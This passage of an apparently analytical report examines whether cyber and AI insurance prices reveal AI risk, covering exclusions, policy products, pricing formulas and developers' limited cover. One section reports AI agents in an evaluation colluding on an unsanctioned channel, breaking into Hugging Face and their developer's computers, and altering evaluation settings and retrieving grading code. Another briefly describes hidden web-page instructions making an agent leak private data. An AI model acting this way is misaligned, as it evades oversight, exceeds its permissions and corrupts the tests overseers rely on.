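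Some of Merck's insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in a decision released in January 2022, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. The judges thought the wording, which insurers had used for decades, referred to ordinary military action and not to an attack on a company's accounting software. The parties settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear the case. An underwriter who had foreseen NotPetya perfectly might still have charged nothing for it, believing the exclusion applied. The cost of asbestos had similarly depended on how courts read old policies.

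Lloyd's responded in August 2022 by telling its syndicates that, from the end of March 2023, their cyber policies must exclude at least those state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function. The exclusions made the cover clearer, though proving which government ordered an attack can take years. They also removed some of the most extreme potential losses from the premium, so the price of a policy can fall while the danger of a state-backed attack grows.

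Lloyd's has also estimated the losses from an extreme cyberattack. In a scenario it developed with Cambridge researchers and published in 2023, hackers disrupt a major payments network, and the world economy loses $3.5 trillion over five years, about 200 times the cyber premiums forecast for 2026. Most of that loss would fall on people and companies without cyber insurance. Hinton cites a study by two international financial bodies that found insurance covers only about 1 percent of economic losses from cyber incidents.

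An underpriced portfolio can look healthy for years even if the losses it faces are much smaller than in that scenario. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies at 2,000 dollars each and pays 100 unrelated claims a year, averaging 100,000 dollars. Its loss ratio is 50 percent. Suppose each year also carries a 2 percent chance that a fault at a shared cloud provider leads to claims from 2,000 customers. At the same average claim, that event would cost 200 million dollars, or ten years of premiums. Including it raises the average loss ratio to 70 percent, but the insurer has an 82 percent chance of avoiding one for a decade. If competitors judge the business by its recent claims, they may cut prices until premiums leave nothing to pay for a shared fault.

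According to the NAIC, three companies provide over 60 percent of the world's cloud infrastructure, and each had a significant outage in 2025. In November 2026, analysts' estimates of insured losses from a Microsoft outage ranged from 100 million to 700 million dollars, even though the outage had already happened. AI is even more concentrated. Trout and colleagues report that three providers' models account for over 80 percent of business deployments.

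### Cyber prices since 2020

Ransomware is the best test of whether cyber insurance prices give warning. Claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020, and Schwarcz and Wolff report that the increase surprised insurers. Insurers then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. The table shows the broker Marsh's index, which compares renewal prices with those a year earlier.

| Quarter | Change in cyber prices from a year earlier | Attacks and claims |
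|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2020 | US: up 17% | Ransomware claims have been surging since 2019 |
| Last quarter of 2021 | US: up 130% | Insurers are still reacting to the surge |
| Last quarter of 2022 | US: up 28% | Increases are slowing |
| Third quarter of 2023 | World: first fall | |
| Last quarter of 2025 | World: down 7%; US: down 3% | US claims rise 20% over the year |
| Third quarter of 2026 | World: down 4%; US: flat | Attacks surge in the following month |

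An American company that renewed each autumn and paid the average increase would have been paying about 3.4 times its 2019 price by the end of 2022. The largest increases came a year or more after the surge in claims began, so prices lagged the risk. They probably also rose too far, since by 2024, after several quarters of price cuts, American insurers were still paying out only 48.7 percent of premiums in claims. The higher prices may have included the cost of scarce capital, as in other hard markets, and an extra charge because insurers had just learned how poor the models were.

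The fall in prices after 2023 is harder to judge. Some of it was surely a correction, and customers had better safeguards than in 2020, partly because insurers had demanded them. Dyson (2026) reports, from interviews with insurers and brokers, that prices in mid-2026 were still above their level before 2019. But prices kept falling after losses had started to rise, a situation the NAIC called "the inverse of the 2021 hard market". Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports AM Best's finding that the American loss ratio rose from 48.7 to 53 percent in 2025, the first time it had passed 50 since the ransomware surge. With unchanged claims, a 3 percent price cut would have raised it only to 50.2 percent, so most of the increase seems to have come from claims.

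American insurers reported 20 percent more cyber claims in 2025, but they also had 33 percent more policies, mostly small amounts of cyber cover added to other business insurance, so the rise in claims is weaker evidence of growing risk than it seems. Figures from the insurer Chubb are more useful because they separate customers by size. Among companies with revenue of at least 1 billion dollars, claims fell from about 15 to 10 per 100 policies, while the average claim doubled from 2.2 million to 4.4 million dollars, so the average cost per policy rose by a third, from 330,000 to 440,000 dollars. For small and midsize companies, the average claim fell by about a third, a difference that a single index of cyber prices hides.

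Large attacks did not stop the decline either. In 2025, hackers halted production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for more than a month. Dyson reports that this and other prominent attacks did not raise prices, partly because some of the victims had little or no insurance. Insurers respond to losses they have to pay, so an attack can do enormous harm without changing the premium. S&P Global (2025) found that the year's most prominent attacks had not led insurers to withdraw from the industries affected.

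In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. One executive told Dyson that insurers would have to scan customers for weaknesses as thoroughly as attackers did. But British companies with revenue between 1 billion and 5 billion pounds were renewing their cover at prices 19 percent lower on average, and a Marsh broker described claims in Britain as "relatively benign". An underwriter at Markel said that insurers had not yet seen much of the mass exploitation people feared.

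Attacks increased sharply that autumn. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI tools (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). In a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms, many put October's increase in breaches at between 30 and 100 percent (Satter, *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, 2026). Marsh's clients reported 105 incidents in the last two weeks of October, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May. Nobody can say exactly how many of these attacks used AI, but the increase appears in data from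 several countries.

The latest Marsh index, for July to September, showed almost no sign of a danger that security researchers were already discussing openly. Hemenway reports that cyber prices fell worldwide for the thirteenth consecutive quarter, though American prices had stopped falling. That pause may have reflected some concern about AI, since Marsh found underwriters looking more closely at AI-related exposures, but it may equally have reflected the higher loss ratio of 2025. Either way, insurers with their own money at risk had not charged more for the danger.

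It is too early to know how far prices will follow. Most policies last a year, so a company that renewed in September keeps its old price until the following September. Insurers may also be able to cover a brief surge in claims from the margin already in their prices. Sano (2026), in *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Drive Claims Surge at Japan Insurers*, reports that Tokio Marine received three times its usual number of cyber claims in October but still expected losses to stay within its plan for the year. One month at three times the normal rate adds about 17 percent to a year's claims. If the average claim stayed the same size, such a month would raise an insurer's loss ratio from 53 percent to about 62 percent. If claims stayed at three times their normal level all year, the ratio would reach 159 percent, and the insurer would have to raise prices or stop selling.

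*US cyber rates plateau after 13 quarters of decline* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that S&P Global Ratings expects American cyber insurance prices could rise in the second half of 2027. That would be about a year after the surge, a delay similar to the one after ransomware. The agency still sees prices under pressure in Europe.

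## Today's AI policies: what they cover and how they are priced

Most businesses with insurance against mistakes by AI have it only because their policies don't mention AI. If a chatbot gives a customer bad financial advice, an ordinary professional liability policy may pay, much as it would if an employee had given the advice. This is another case of silent cover. Trout and colleagues, citing the broker Aon, report that such policies accounted for over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. These agents plan and take actions, such as moving money or changing software, with little or no human oversight.

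Insurers have no separate price for that exposure and often don't know how large it is. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only a fifth of businesses in a separate survey reported mature oversight of autonomous agents. The underwriters may have picked better-run companies to insure, but Trout and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap. Customers are also unsure what their policies cover. Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology* warns that a business might rely on cover that its insurer later disputes, or fail to claim for a loss that its policy covers.

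### From silence to exclusions

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies, as they did earlier with cyberattacks. One reason is that AI can repeat a mistake very quickly. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that inspects products on an assembly line. The system may pass a whole defective batch before anyone notices, leaving the manufacturer with thousands of identical claims.

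Verisk's Insurance Services Office writes the standard forms that most American general liability insurers base their policies on. In January 2026 it made three optional AI exclusions available. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for a company's products and finished work.

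The words "arising out of" could apply very broadly. Rosanes writes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a builder who used AI for one cost estimate might lose cover for a later claim on that project. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broader, "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover professional liability, company directors and managers of benefit plans. Insurance Journal reports that this exclusion extends to a policyholder's failure to notice that somebody else produced content with AI, so even a company that avoids AI could lose cover.

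Nobody seems to know how many insurers use these exclusions. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 generative AI exclusion records in state filings up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. There had been none in mid-2025. But each state's filings are recorded separately, so an insurer that files one form in 40 states presumably counts 40 times. Insurers also don't have to use a form that is in force. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' association Big “I”, explains that insurers often file a form to keep the option open and then apply it to selected customers. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the standard exclusions, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still did not address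 AI in September.

AI cover may disappear first from umbrella and excess policies, which accounted for about 40 percent of the AI exclusions that insurers filed between January and late April 2026. Seven insurers filed over 60 percent of all the exclusions. Umbrella and excess policies cover losses above the limits of primary policies, so excluding AI from them removes the part of the premium that would reveal the most about the risk of a catastrophe.

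An insurer might exclude AI under a wide range of beliefs about the danger, as with the nuclear exclusions in home insurance. Prices for the same policy with and without the exclusion would be more informative. If an insurer charged a company 100,000 dollars with the exclusion and 106,000 without it, the 6,000 difference would be its price for AI risk at that company. Such prices may appear, since Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects companies to want to buy back the coverage that exclusions remove. For builders, though, Trades Coverage found no standalone replacement in the regular state-licensed market. John Doyle, who runs the broker Marsh, wants a more nuanced approach and warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", as Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

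### Policies that name AI

A smaller group of insurers sells affirmative cover, which names the risk it insures. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 14 such products and add-ons in insurers' public materials.

Munich Re has sold aiSure, the oldest of these policies, since 2018. It backs an AI vendor's promise to its customers. A vendor might guarantee that its software will catch 95 percent of fraudulent payments. If the share drops to 90 percent because criminals have changed their methods, the vendor owes its customers compensation, and Munich Re covers it up to a limit for each guarantee. The premium depends on volume, and regular reports help Munich Re notice a growing problem. Payouts depend on measured performance, so nobody has to sue. That probably makes aiSure's price the most direct measure of reliability in this market, but only for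 tasks with measurable results.

Armilla's liability policy, launched in April 2025, pays what a business owes to others because of an AI model's error or an agent's failure. Armilla raised the limit to 25 million dollars in January 2026. It also sells a product warranty, which vendors use to win corporate customers.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in July 2025 and offers up to $50 million in coverage. Its policy covers an AI agent's hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), data leaks and intellectual property infringements. AIUC ties the insurance to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. The standard addresses hallucinations by prescribing filters that check answers against their sources, and citations that users can see. The main international standard for managing AI doesn't mention hallucinations. Outside evaluators test the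 agent every quarter, and it must reach set scores to keep its certificate. AIUC also revises the standard quarterly. AIUC-1 doesn't include controls for the companies that supply the underlying models.

Testudo, which began selling AI liability cover in January 2026, told S&P Global that it can quote within an hour, based on the customer's model provider, what the customer uses the model for, and the customer's business more broadly. It also scans American lawsuits to see where liability is coming from. An hour leaves little time to test a customer's system, so the quote probably resembles the cruder kind of cyber premium, which depends mostly on the type of business.

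Newer products are more specialised. HSB, part of Munich Re, launched AI liability cover for small businesses in March 2026, the same month that Marsh and the insurer Apollo announced cover for Uber's driverless rides. Coalition, a cyber insurer, pays for the response to a deepfake, such as a faked video of an executive, but a company that sends money to the impostor may have to claim that loss under a separate crime policy. The insurer CFC is adding explicit AI wording to seven of its main policy types, according to Risk & Insurance's *Worried About AI Risk?*.

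Like the underwriters at Lloyd's, several of these sellers set prices for policies but will not bear most of the losses. Armilla, AIUC and Testudo are managing general agents, firms that design, price and sell policies on behalf of insurers. Chaucer and Axis Capital, for example, back Armilla's policy. Managing general agents usually earn a commission, so they have a reason to sell policies even at prices that are too low. That incentive is weaker when they share in the insurer's profit or loss, and an insurer can withdraw its backing after bad results.

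These policies are still too small and too new to provide much evidence. Trout and colleagues describe them as expensive, in short supply and often narrow, with limits a tenth to a hundredth of what the largest corporate deployments will need. In a survey they cite, over 90 percent of business leaders wanted AI cover and more than two thirds would pay at least 10 percent extra for it, but Risk & Insurance reports that demand has not caught up because large losses have not appeared. According to Ropes & Gray, specialist insurers at Lloyd's often still refuse to cover risks from language models because they consider them too unpredictable to price. Leung and colleagues catalogued limits and launch dates but no premiums, and found no product with a published claims record.

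### Pricing without a claims history

Lawsuits are the closest thing to a loss record, but the count depends heavily on which cases qualify. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) cites more than 700 American lawsuits over generative AI from 2020 to 2025, a count from a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re with Testudo and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Trout and colleagues counted 173 suits from 2023 to 2025 in a university database, but also cite a figure of about 800 AI suits in 2025 alone. Nearly a quarter of the cases in the Gallagher Re report concern patents or copyright, and these are weak evidence of how often a model makes mistakes. Companies that only use AI are the main customers for this insurance, but according to *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers,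 2026), they barely appear in another study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits.

Trout and colleagues therefore propose to price from tests. Trout and three of his 36 co-authors give AIUC as their affiliation, so they have an interest in the method, though the other authors include people from rival insurers, universities and AI developers. Their schematic formula is

$$
\text{premium} = \frac{\text{severity} \times \text{probability} \times \text{usage} \times f_{\text{system}} \times f_{\text{sector}} \times f_{\text{shared}}}{1 - \text{profit margin}} .
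$$

Severity is the cost of an incident. An underwriter can start with the cost of similar human errors, since a leak of customer records costs much the same whoever causes it. Red teaming, in which testers try to break the system, gives an idea of the worst case. The probability comes from trials that imitate the system's normal work. Usage could be the number of requests the company sends to a model, which the provider could report directly. The remaining factors adjust for the system's design and safeguards, the customer's sector, and the chance that one cause will lead to claims from many customers.

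Suppose a bank's chatbot will handle 5 million conversations in a year. In 20,000 simulated conversations it makes four serious errors, or one in 5,000, so the underwriter expects 1,000 in the year. If one error in 1,000 leads to a claim and the average claim costs 50,000 dollars, the expected loss is 50,000 dollars. The underwriter might multiply that by 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.5 for the financial sector and 1.2 for shared failures, which gives 72,000 dollars. If profit is to be 10 percent of the premium, the premium is 80,000 dollars.

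The least certain number in this example is the share of errors that lead to claims. The trials can't measure it, because it depends on whether customers notice an error, suffer a loss and find a lawyer. If the share were one in 200, the premium would be 400,000 dollars with the same chatbot and test results. Insurers can determine the share only from actual claims, and they have few so far.

Trials also reveal little about rare failures. Even if the chatbot had got through all 20,000 conversations without a serious error, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 20,000, since a clean run would happen about 5 percent of the time at that rate. Over 5 million conversations, that would mean 750 serious errors. Red teaming can uncover a rare failure but can't show how often it will happen in ordinary use. The method should work best for frequent, moderate losses, which an insurer would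 soon learn to price from claims anyway.

Tests look more promising for comparing customers. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to make models from different companies reproduce copyrighted books. The results varied dramatically between similarly capable models, apparently because their safeguards differed. An insurer that tested for this could charge companies with weaker safeguards more from the start. Trout and colleagues note that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40 percent after engineering inspections.

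### When many customers share one model

Trout and colleagues say three providers account for over 80 percent of deployments. That figure comes from the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which measured Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's combined share of the market in which businesses pay for access to a provider's models. It leaves out companies that run models on their own computers, so the three providers' share of all deployments may be lower. Their share is still large enough that one faulty update could cause losses at thousands of companies at once, as a failure at a cloud provider could.

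Multiplying the premium by an allowance for shared failures does not deal with this very well, because if the bank halved its own error rate, the formula would also halve the charge for a failure at the model provider, even though that failure might hurt the bank just as much as before. An insurer would do better to add a separate amount for each provider its customers depend on. To do that, it would need to estimate how often a provider fails badly, which it cannot learn from testing a single customer's system.

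For now, Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses that start with the model provider. That would protect insurers but might be hard to apply. When a chatbot gives a customer the wrong refund policy, the model may have hallucinated or the company may have given it the wrong documents, and telling the two apart requires detailed logs. The exclusion would also remove the part of the price that depends most on the quality of the underlying model.

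### Which risks insurers will take

Leung and colleagues tried to map what the market covers. They listed 55 threats, mostly from security catalogues, and 26 insurance items: the 14 AI products, six ordinary kinds of policy and six exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations and settled disagreements by discussion. They coded 243 as covered, 127 as silent and 91 as excluded. For the other 969, the insurer had taken no public position or the threat had nothing to do with the product.

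Cover therefore appears in slightly more than half of the combinations with any position, but that is an upper bound. The coders counted a threat as covered if the insurer's marketing named it, whatever the contract said. They also treated Verisk's forms as excluding only three threats, although a court might read them much more broadly. The map gives products equal weight regardless of their limits.

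The paper uses six criteria, adapted from a 1982 book by Baruch Berliner, to assess why some risks fall outside cover. The table shows the results for three of the threats. "Shadow AI" is employees' use of AI tools without permission.

| Criterion | Hallucination | Shadow AI | Failure of a shared model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Met | Partly met | Met |
| Insurers can estimate their probability and size | Met | Partly met | Partly met |
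| Losses are independent of one another | Met | Met | Not met |
| The largest possible loss has a limit | Met | Partly met | Not met |
| Customers can afford an adequate premium | Met | Partly met | Not met |
| Losses are not deliberate | Met | Not met | Met |

The assessment of hallucination looks too favorable, because two companies that use the same model may get the same false answer to the same question. Their losses are therefore not fully independent.

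Leung and colleagues place three threats outside conventional insurance. The first is a design flaw that the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent can read private data, takes in untrusted material and can send messages out. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page that make the agent send out the private data. The remedy is to remove one of the three abilities before considering insurance. The second is "AI-washing", in which a company knowingly exaggerates its use of AI. Liability policies generally don't cover deliberate falsehoods. The third, the failure of a shared provider, is the only one that Leung and colleagues consider a new problem for insurance. None of the products they studied covers the combined losses that would fall on many insurers at once.

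The 55 threats include "rogue agents" at an individual company, but not an engineered pandemic or a general loss of human control over AI. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide limited cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above that.

Insurance coverage doesn't closely match publicly reported harms. A companion study by Leung and colleagues matched AI threats to 3,054 incidents reported from 2024 to 2026. Seven products cover model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, but the study found no incidents of it. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift may still cause harm, because a slow decline in accuracy seldom makes the news.

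### Could premiums show a trend in reliability?

The prices of these policies mainly reflect the risk of errors, leaks and lawsuits at companies that use or sell AI. These harms are far less severe than the worst risks from AI, but a steady fall in prices might still show that models were becoming more reliable.

AIUC has tried to measure that trend without using prices. It combined four indicators of incidents (a public database, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic) and compared them with an index of AI usage. From 2023 to 2025, incidents rose 3.8-fold and usage 19-fold, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80 percent. The estimated fall is between 69 and 89 percent if any one data series is left out.

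Trout and colleagues, who publish the index, warn against drawing strong conclusions from it. It has only three yearly points, some 2023 data are missing, and the incidents include blocked misuse and unproven allegations as well as real harm. Consumer use dominates the usage figures, and companies have reasons to hide their failures. OpenAI's moderation reports and actions grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the rate per message fell by only 12 percent. The overall index fell by more than half per year on average. Better detection may have raised OpenAI's count of violations, but the contrast suggests that the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

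If AI premiums had followed the incident index, they would have risen nearly fourfold while each use became about five times safer. An outsider would have to divide premiums by usage to see the trend in risk per use. Trout and colleagues want regulators to collect premiums, policy counts and loss ratios for AI cover, but they don't list usage. Even the price per use could mislead, because companies are giving AI more important work. If incidents became five times rarer per use but five times more expensive, the price per use would not change. The well-known case of 2022 was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy, and by 2025 families were suing over deaths.

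Comparing quotes for different models in the same month would avoid some of this. A broker could ask Testudo to quote for the same business twice, changing only the model provider. The customer, the market and the insurer's capital would be the same, so the difference in price would reflect Testudo's view of the two models for that use. Part of the difference might come from copyright suits or from some providers' promises to cover customers' legal costs, but the quotes would still provide a ranking from someone other than the developers.

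An insurer that sets premiums from evaluation scores would add less information, since anyone with the scores could rank the models without it. It would contribute something of its own later, when it could use claims to check which tests had predicted losses. Those claims will come from models that ordinary companies already use, not from a developer's newest model while only the developer is running it.

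## The cover frontier developers hold and what it leaves out

Anthropic and OpenAI carry ordinary business insurance, but insurers have not offered either company full cover for the harm its models might do. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October so that it could sell shares to the public, which requires a company to disclose whatever might hurt investors. Anthropic lists "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic also tells investors that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents, as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*.

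EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) gives the fuller warning that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident. Missing expertise is the worse problem for anyone using premiums to estimate risk. An insurer that is short of money can still estimate the risk well and price a small policy accordingly, but if an insurer doesn't understand the risk, its price will reveal little about the danger, however large the policy.

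The warning is weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. Disclosing a danger makes it harder for shareholders to sue over it, so a company's lawyers have good reason to include remote dangers. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic devoted 93 of 335 pages to risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. But a company selling shares also wants to reassure investors. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down, and complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly.

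Anthropic's best-known liability loss came from a copyright suit, not a dangerous model. It agreed in 2025 to settle the suit for $1.5 billion, and Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that its insurance did not pay the full sum. Anthropic covered part of it from its own resources, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, though EconoFact notes that the size of that part is unclear. A policy that paid such claims would cost more for a developer that had been careless about copyright, however safe its models were.

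Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to pay somebody else's losses without limit. AI companies commonly promise to protect business customers if a copyright owner sues over a model's output. Such promises concentrate many customers' losses in one company. If 2,000 customers each owed $1 million because of the same fault, the developer would owe $2 billion, and a policy with a $300 million limit would pay at most 15 percent of it. Liability insurers also often exclude liabilities a company has only because of a contract.

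Another disclosure concerns the rising cost of directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when shareholders or others sue a company's leaders. This cover usually becomes more expensive when a company goes public and gains many new shareholders who could sue, so the increase needn't reflect any change in Anthropic's models.

### OpenAI's $300 million

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with help from the broker Aon (Criddle and Harris, 2025, *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*). Insurance Journal notes that another of the newspaper's sources put the figure significantly lower, but all of the sources agreed that it fell far short of the potential claims. Even the higher figure is only a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement.

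The disagreement over the limit also makes the price harder to interpret. If OpenAI paid $6 million a year, the rate on line would be 2 percent with a limit of $300 million and 6 percent with a limit of $100 million. An outsider would need to know the premium, the limit and the exclusions to use the price at all.

OpenAI had also considered setting aside some of the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors, or founding a captive insurer. *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* (Naik, 2026) reports that captives are already spreading among AI data centres, but those insure physical risks, not harm that a model does to the public. Neither a reserve nor a captive would provide an independent price for the risk, unless the captive bought reinsurance and disclosed what it paid.

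Some developers may now have so much money that they don't need the cover insurers can sell them. In his 2025 study, Trout thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay an unexpected $20 billion judgment, and that Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, probably could not unless it raised more money. By October 2026 Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. It has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing, so victims might have to compete with suppliers for that money. Still, a policy like OpenAI's would add only about 0.2 percent to Anthropic's funds. Such a company might reasonably decide not to buy one, and there would then be no premium from which to estimate its risk.

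### Why insurers commit so little of their capital

Trout estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions, and some companies hold several. American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of surplus, the capital left after setting aside what they expect to owe, so $20 billion is less than 2 percent of it.

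That capital already backs other policies. Trout divides yearly premiums of about $0.9 trillion by an assumed rate on line of 2 to 3 percent, which gives total limits of $30 trillion to $45 trillion. On those figures, insurers have sold $27 to $41 of cover for every dollar of capital. The estimate is rough, and in the main text Trout guesses that the ratio is at most about ten. At either ratio, insurers can pay their claims only because most of their customers' losses are unrelated to one another.

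Suppose an insurer sells $100 million of cover to each of 1,000 companies, and each company has a 1 percent yearly chance of losing the full amount. In one version, the losses are independent. In the other, all the companies depend on the same AI model, and a single failure would cost each of them the full $100 million. The insurer wants enough money to survive all but the worst year in a thousand, and its investors want an extra 5 percent a year on the capital they put at risk. The table leaves out expenses.

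| Billions of dollars | Independent losses | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Total limits | 100 | 100 |
| Expected claims | 1 | 1 |
| Claims the insurer must be able to pay | 2.1 | 100 |
| Capital needed beyond expected claims | 1.1 | 99 |
| Yearly cost of that capital | 0.06 | 4.95 |
| Premium | 1.06 | 5.95 |

The shared failure has the same expected claims but costs more than five times as much to insure, and it would tie up about 9 percent of the whole American industry's capital. According to Asianet Newsable, Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, described this problem when he said that insurers could not afford "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" from a model provider's mistake.

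An AI disaster could also lead to claims under cyber, property and professional policies while lowering the value of the shares in which insurers invest their reserves. An insurer comfortable with each policy separately might still refuse to sell another one covering the same event.

The limit of about $20 billion could rise. Insurers paid $32.5 billion across many policies after the attacks of September 2001, and higher premiums might attract more capital to AI risks. As with nuclear power, insurers' unwillingness to sell more cover doesn't show that they expect a catastrophe.

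### From harm to a priced loss

Even if a developer held a $20 billion policy, much of the harm its models could do would not affect the premium. The insurer would pay only if someone were legally liable, the victims could prove what caused the harm, the policy covered that kind of loss, courts were able to award damages, and the insurer itself were solvent. Even then, it would pay only up to the policy limit.

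Let *p* be the yearly chance of an event and *H* the harm it does to others. Let *q* be the chance that victims establish liability and causation, *v* the chance that the policy covers the loss, and *w* the chance that courts and insurers still function. If *l* is the limit, the event adds this much to the insurer's expected loss:

$$
E[\text{payout}] = p \times q \times v \times w \times \min(H, l) .
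$$

An outsider wants to know *p* and *H*, but the insurer needs only the product. If *q* or *v* is small, even a large change in *p* barely affects the price.

Trout thinks developers' existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Policies also cap the payout per claim, and this cap can be far below the annual limit. In his example, a technology company with a limit of $5 million per claim suffers a data breach affecting 100,000 customers. If the customers file 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total, because suits arising from one breach count as one claim. Thousands of suits over a single faulty model might also count as one claim.

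### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation's scoring worked. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), OpenAI also disclosed that five agents had run commands on its own research computers on 19 July, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

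Causation is unusually easy to establish here, because OpenAI was running the agents and METR could examine what they had done and why. Liability is less certain, because negligence law generally holds people responsible only for harm that a reasonable person could have anticipated, and courts have rarely had to decide what a developer should anticipate from its agents during a test. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026).

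Insurance might not pay even if OpenAI lost. Professional liability policies usually cover mistakes in work for customers, and OpenAI wasn't working for Hugging Face when it ran the evaluation. General liability policies cover bodily injury and damage to physical property, and a computer break-in may involve neither. Trout thinks some cyber policies might cover a developer sued over a negligently built agent, but calls this unusual. OpenAI's special cover for emerging AI risks might fit better, depending on its terms. If California wins civil penalties, OpenAI may have to pay them itself, because many policies exclude fines and some states forbid insuring them.

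The $300 million limit probably wouldn't matter, since investigating and repairing one company's systems should cost far less. The cover's larger omission is harm that could have happened but didn't. The agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own computers is arguably the more worrying event, because they interfered with the system that was supposed to test them. But it hurt nobody outside the company, so a liability insurer would owe nothing for it.

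An underwriter who learned of the intrusion should still expect worse incidents and raise the price. But the nuclear pool responded little to Three Mile Island, and cyber insurers responded late to ransomware, which suggests that underwriters can't be relied on to do this.

### An AI-enabled pandemic

Suppose someone uses an AI model to help make and release a virus that does as much damage as COVID-19. Victims who sued the developer would have to show that the virus came from a laboratory, and that the person who made it used this model and would have failed without it. That person may also have consulted other models and textbooks. A court might also hold the criminal responsible rather than the developer, a difficulty Farquhar and colleagues foresaw with research that terrorists misuse.

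If the victims won, the insurer could still dispute coverage. Many insurers added exclusions for communicable disease after 2020, and a war exclusion might apply if a government had released the virus. Even if the insurer paid in full, a policy with a $20 billion limit would cover only about an eighth of 1 percent of the $16 trillion that Weil cites as COVID-19's cost to the United States. Insurers would also face life, health and business claims from the same pandemic while their investments fell in value. Many courts closed or slowed down in 2020 and might again.

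The next table applies the formula to both events for a policy with a $300 million limit. The probabilities are invented to show how the steps combine.

| | Agents break into another company | AI-enabled pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance | 20% | 0.1% |
| Harm to others | $50 million | $16 trillion |
| Expected harm per year | $10 million | $16 billion |
| Chance that victims prove liability and causation | 50% | 10% |
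| Chance that the policy covers it | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that courts and insurers still function | 100% | 80% |
| Most the policy would pay | $50 million | $300 million |
| Expected payout per year | $2.5 million | $12,000 |

The pandemic has 1,600 times the expected harm of the break-in but contributes less than half of 1 percent of the insurer's expected payout. If the chance of a pandemic rose tenfold, the expected payout would rise by about 4 percent. An outsider watching the premium would see little change, even if the insurer had noticed the higher risk at once and priced it correctly.

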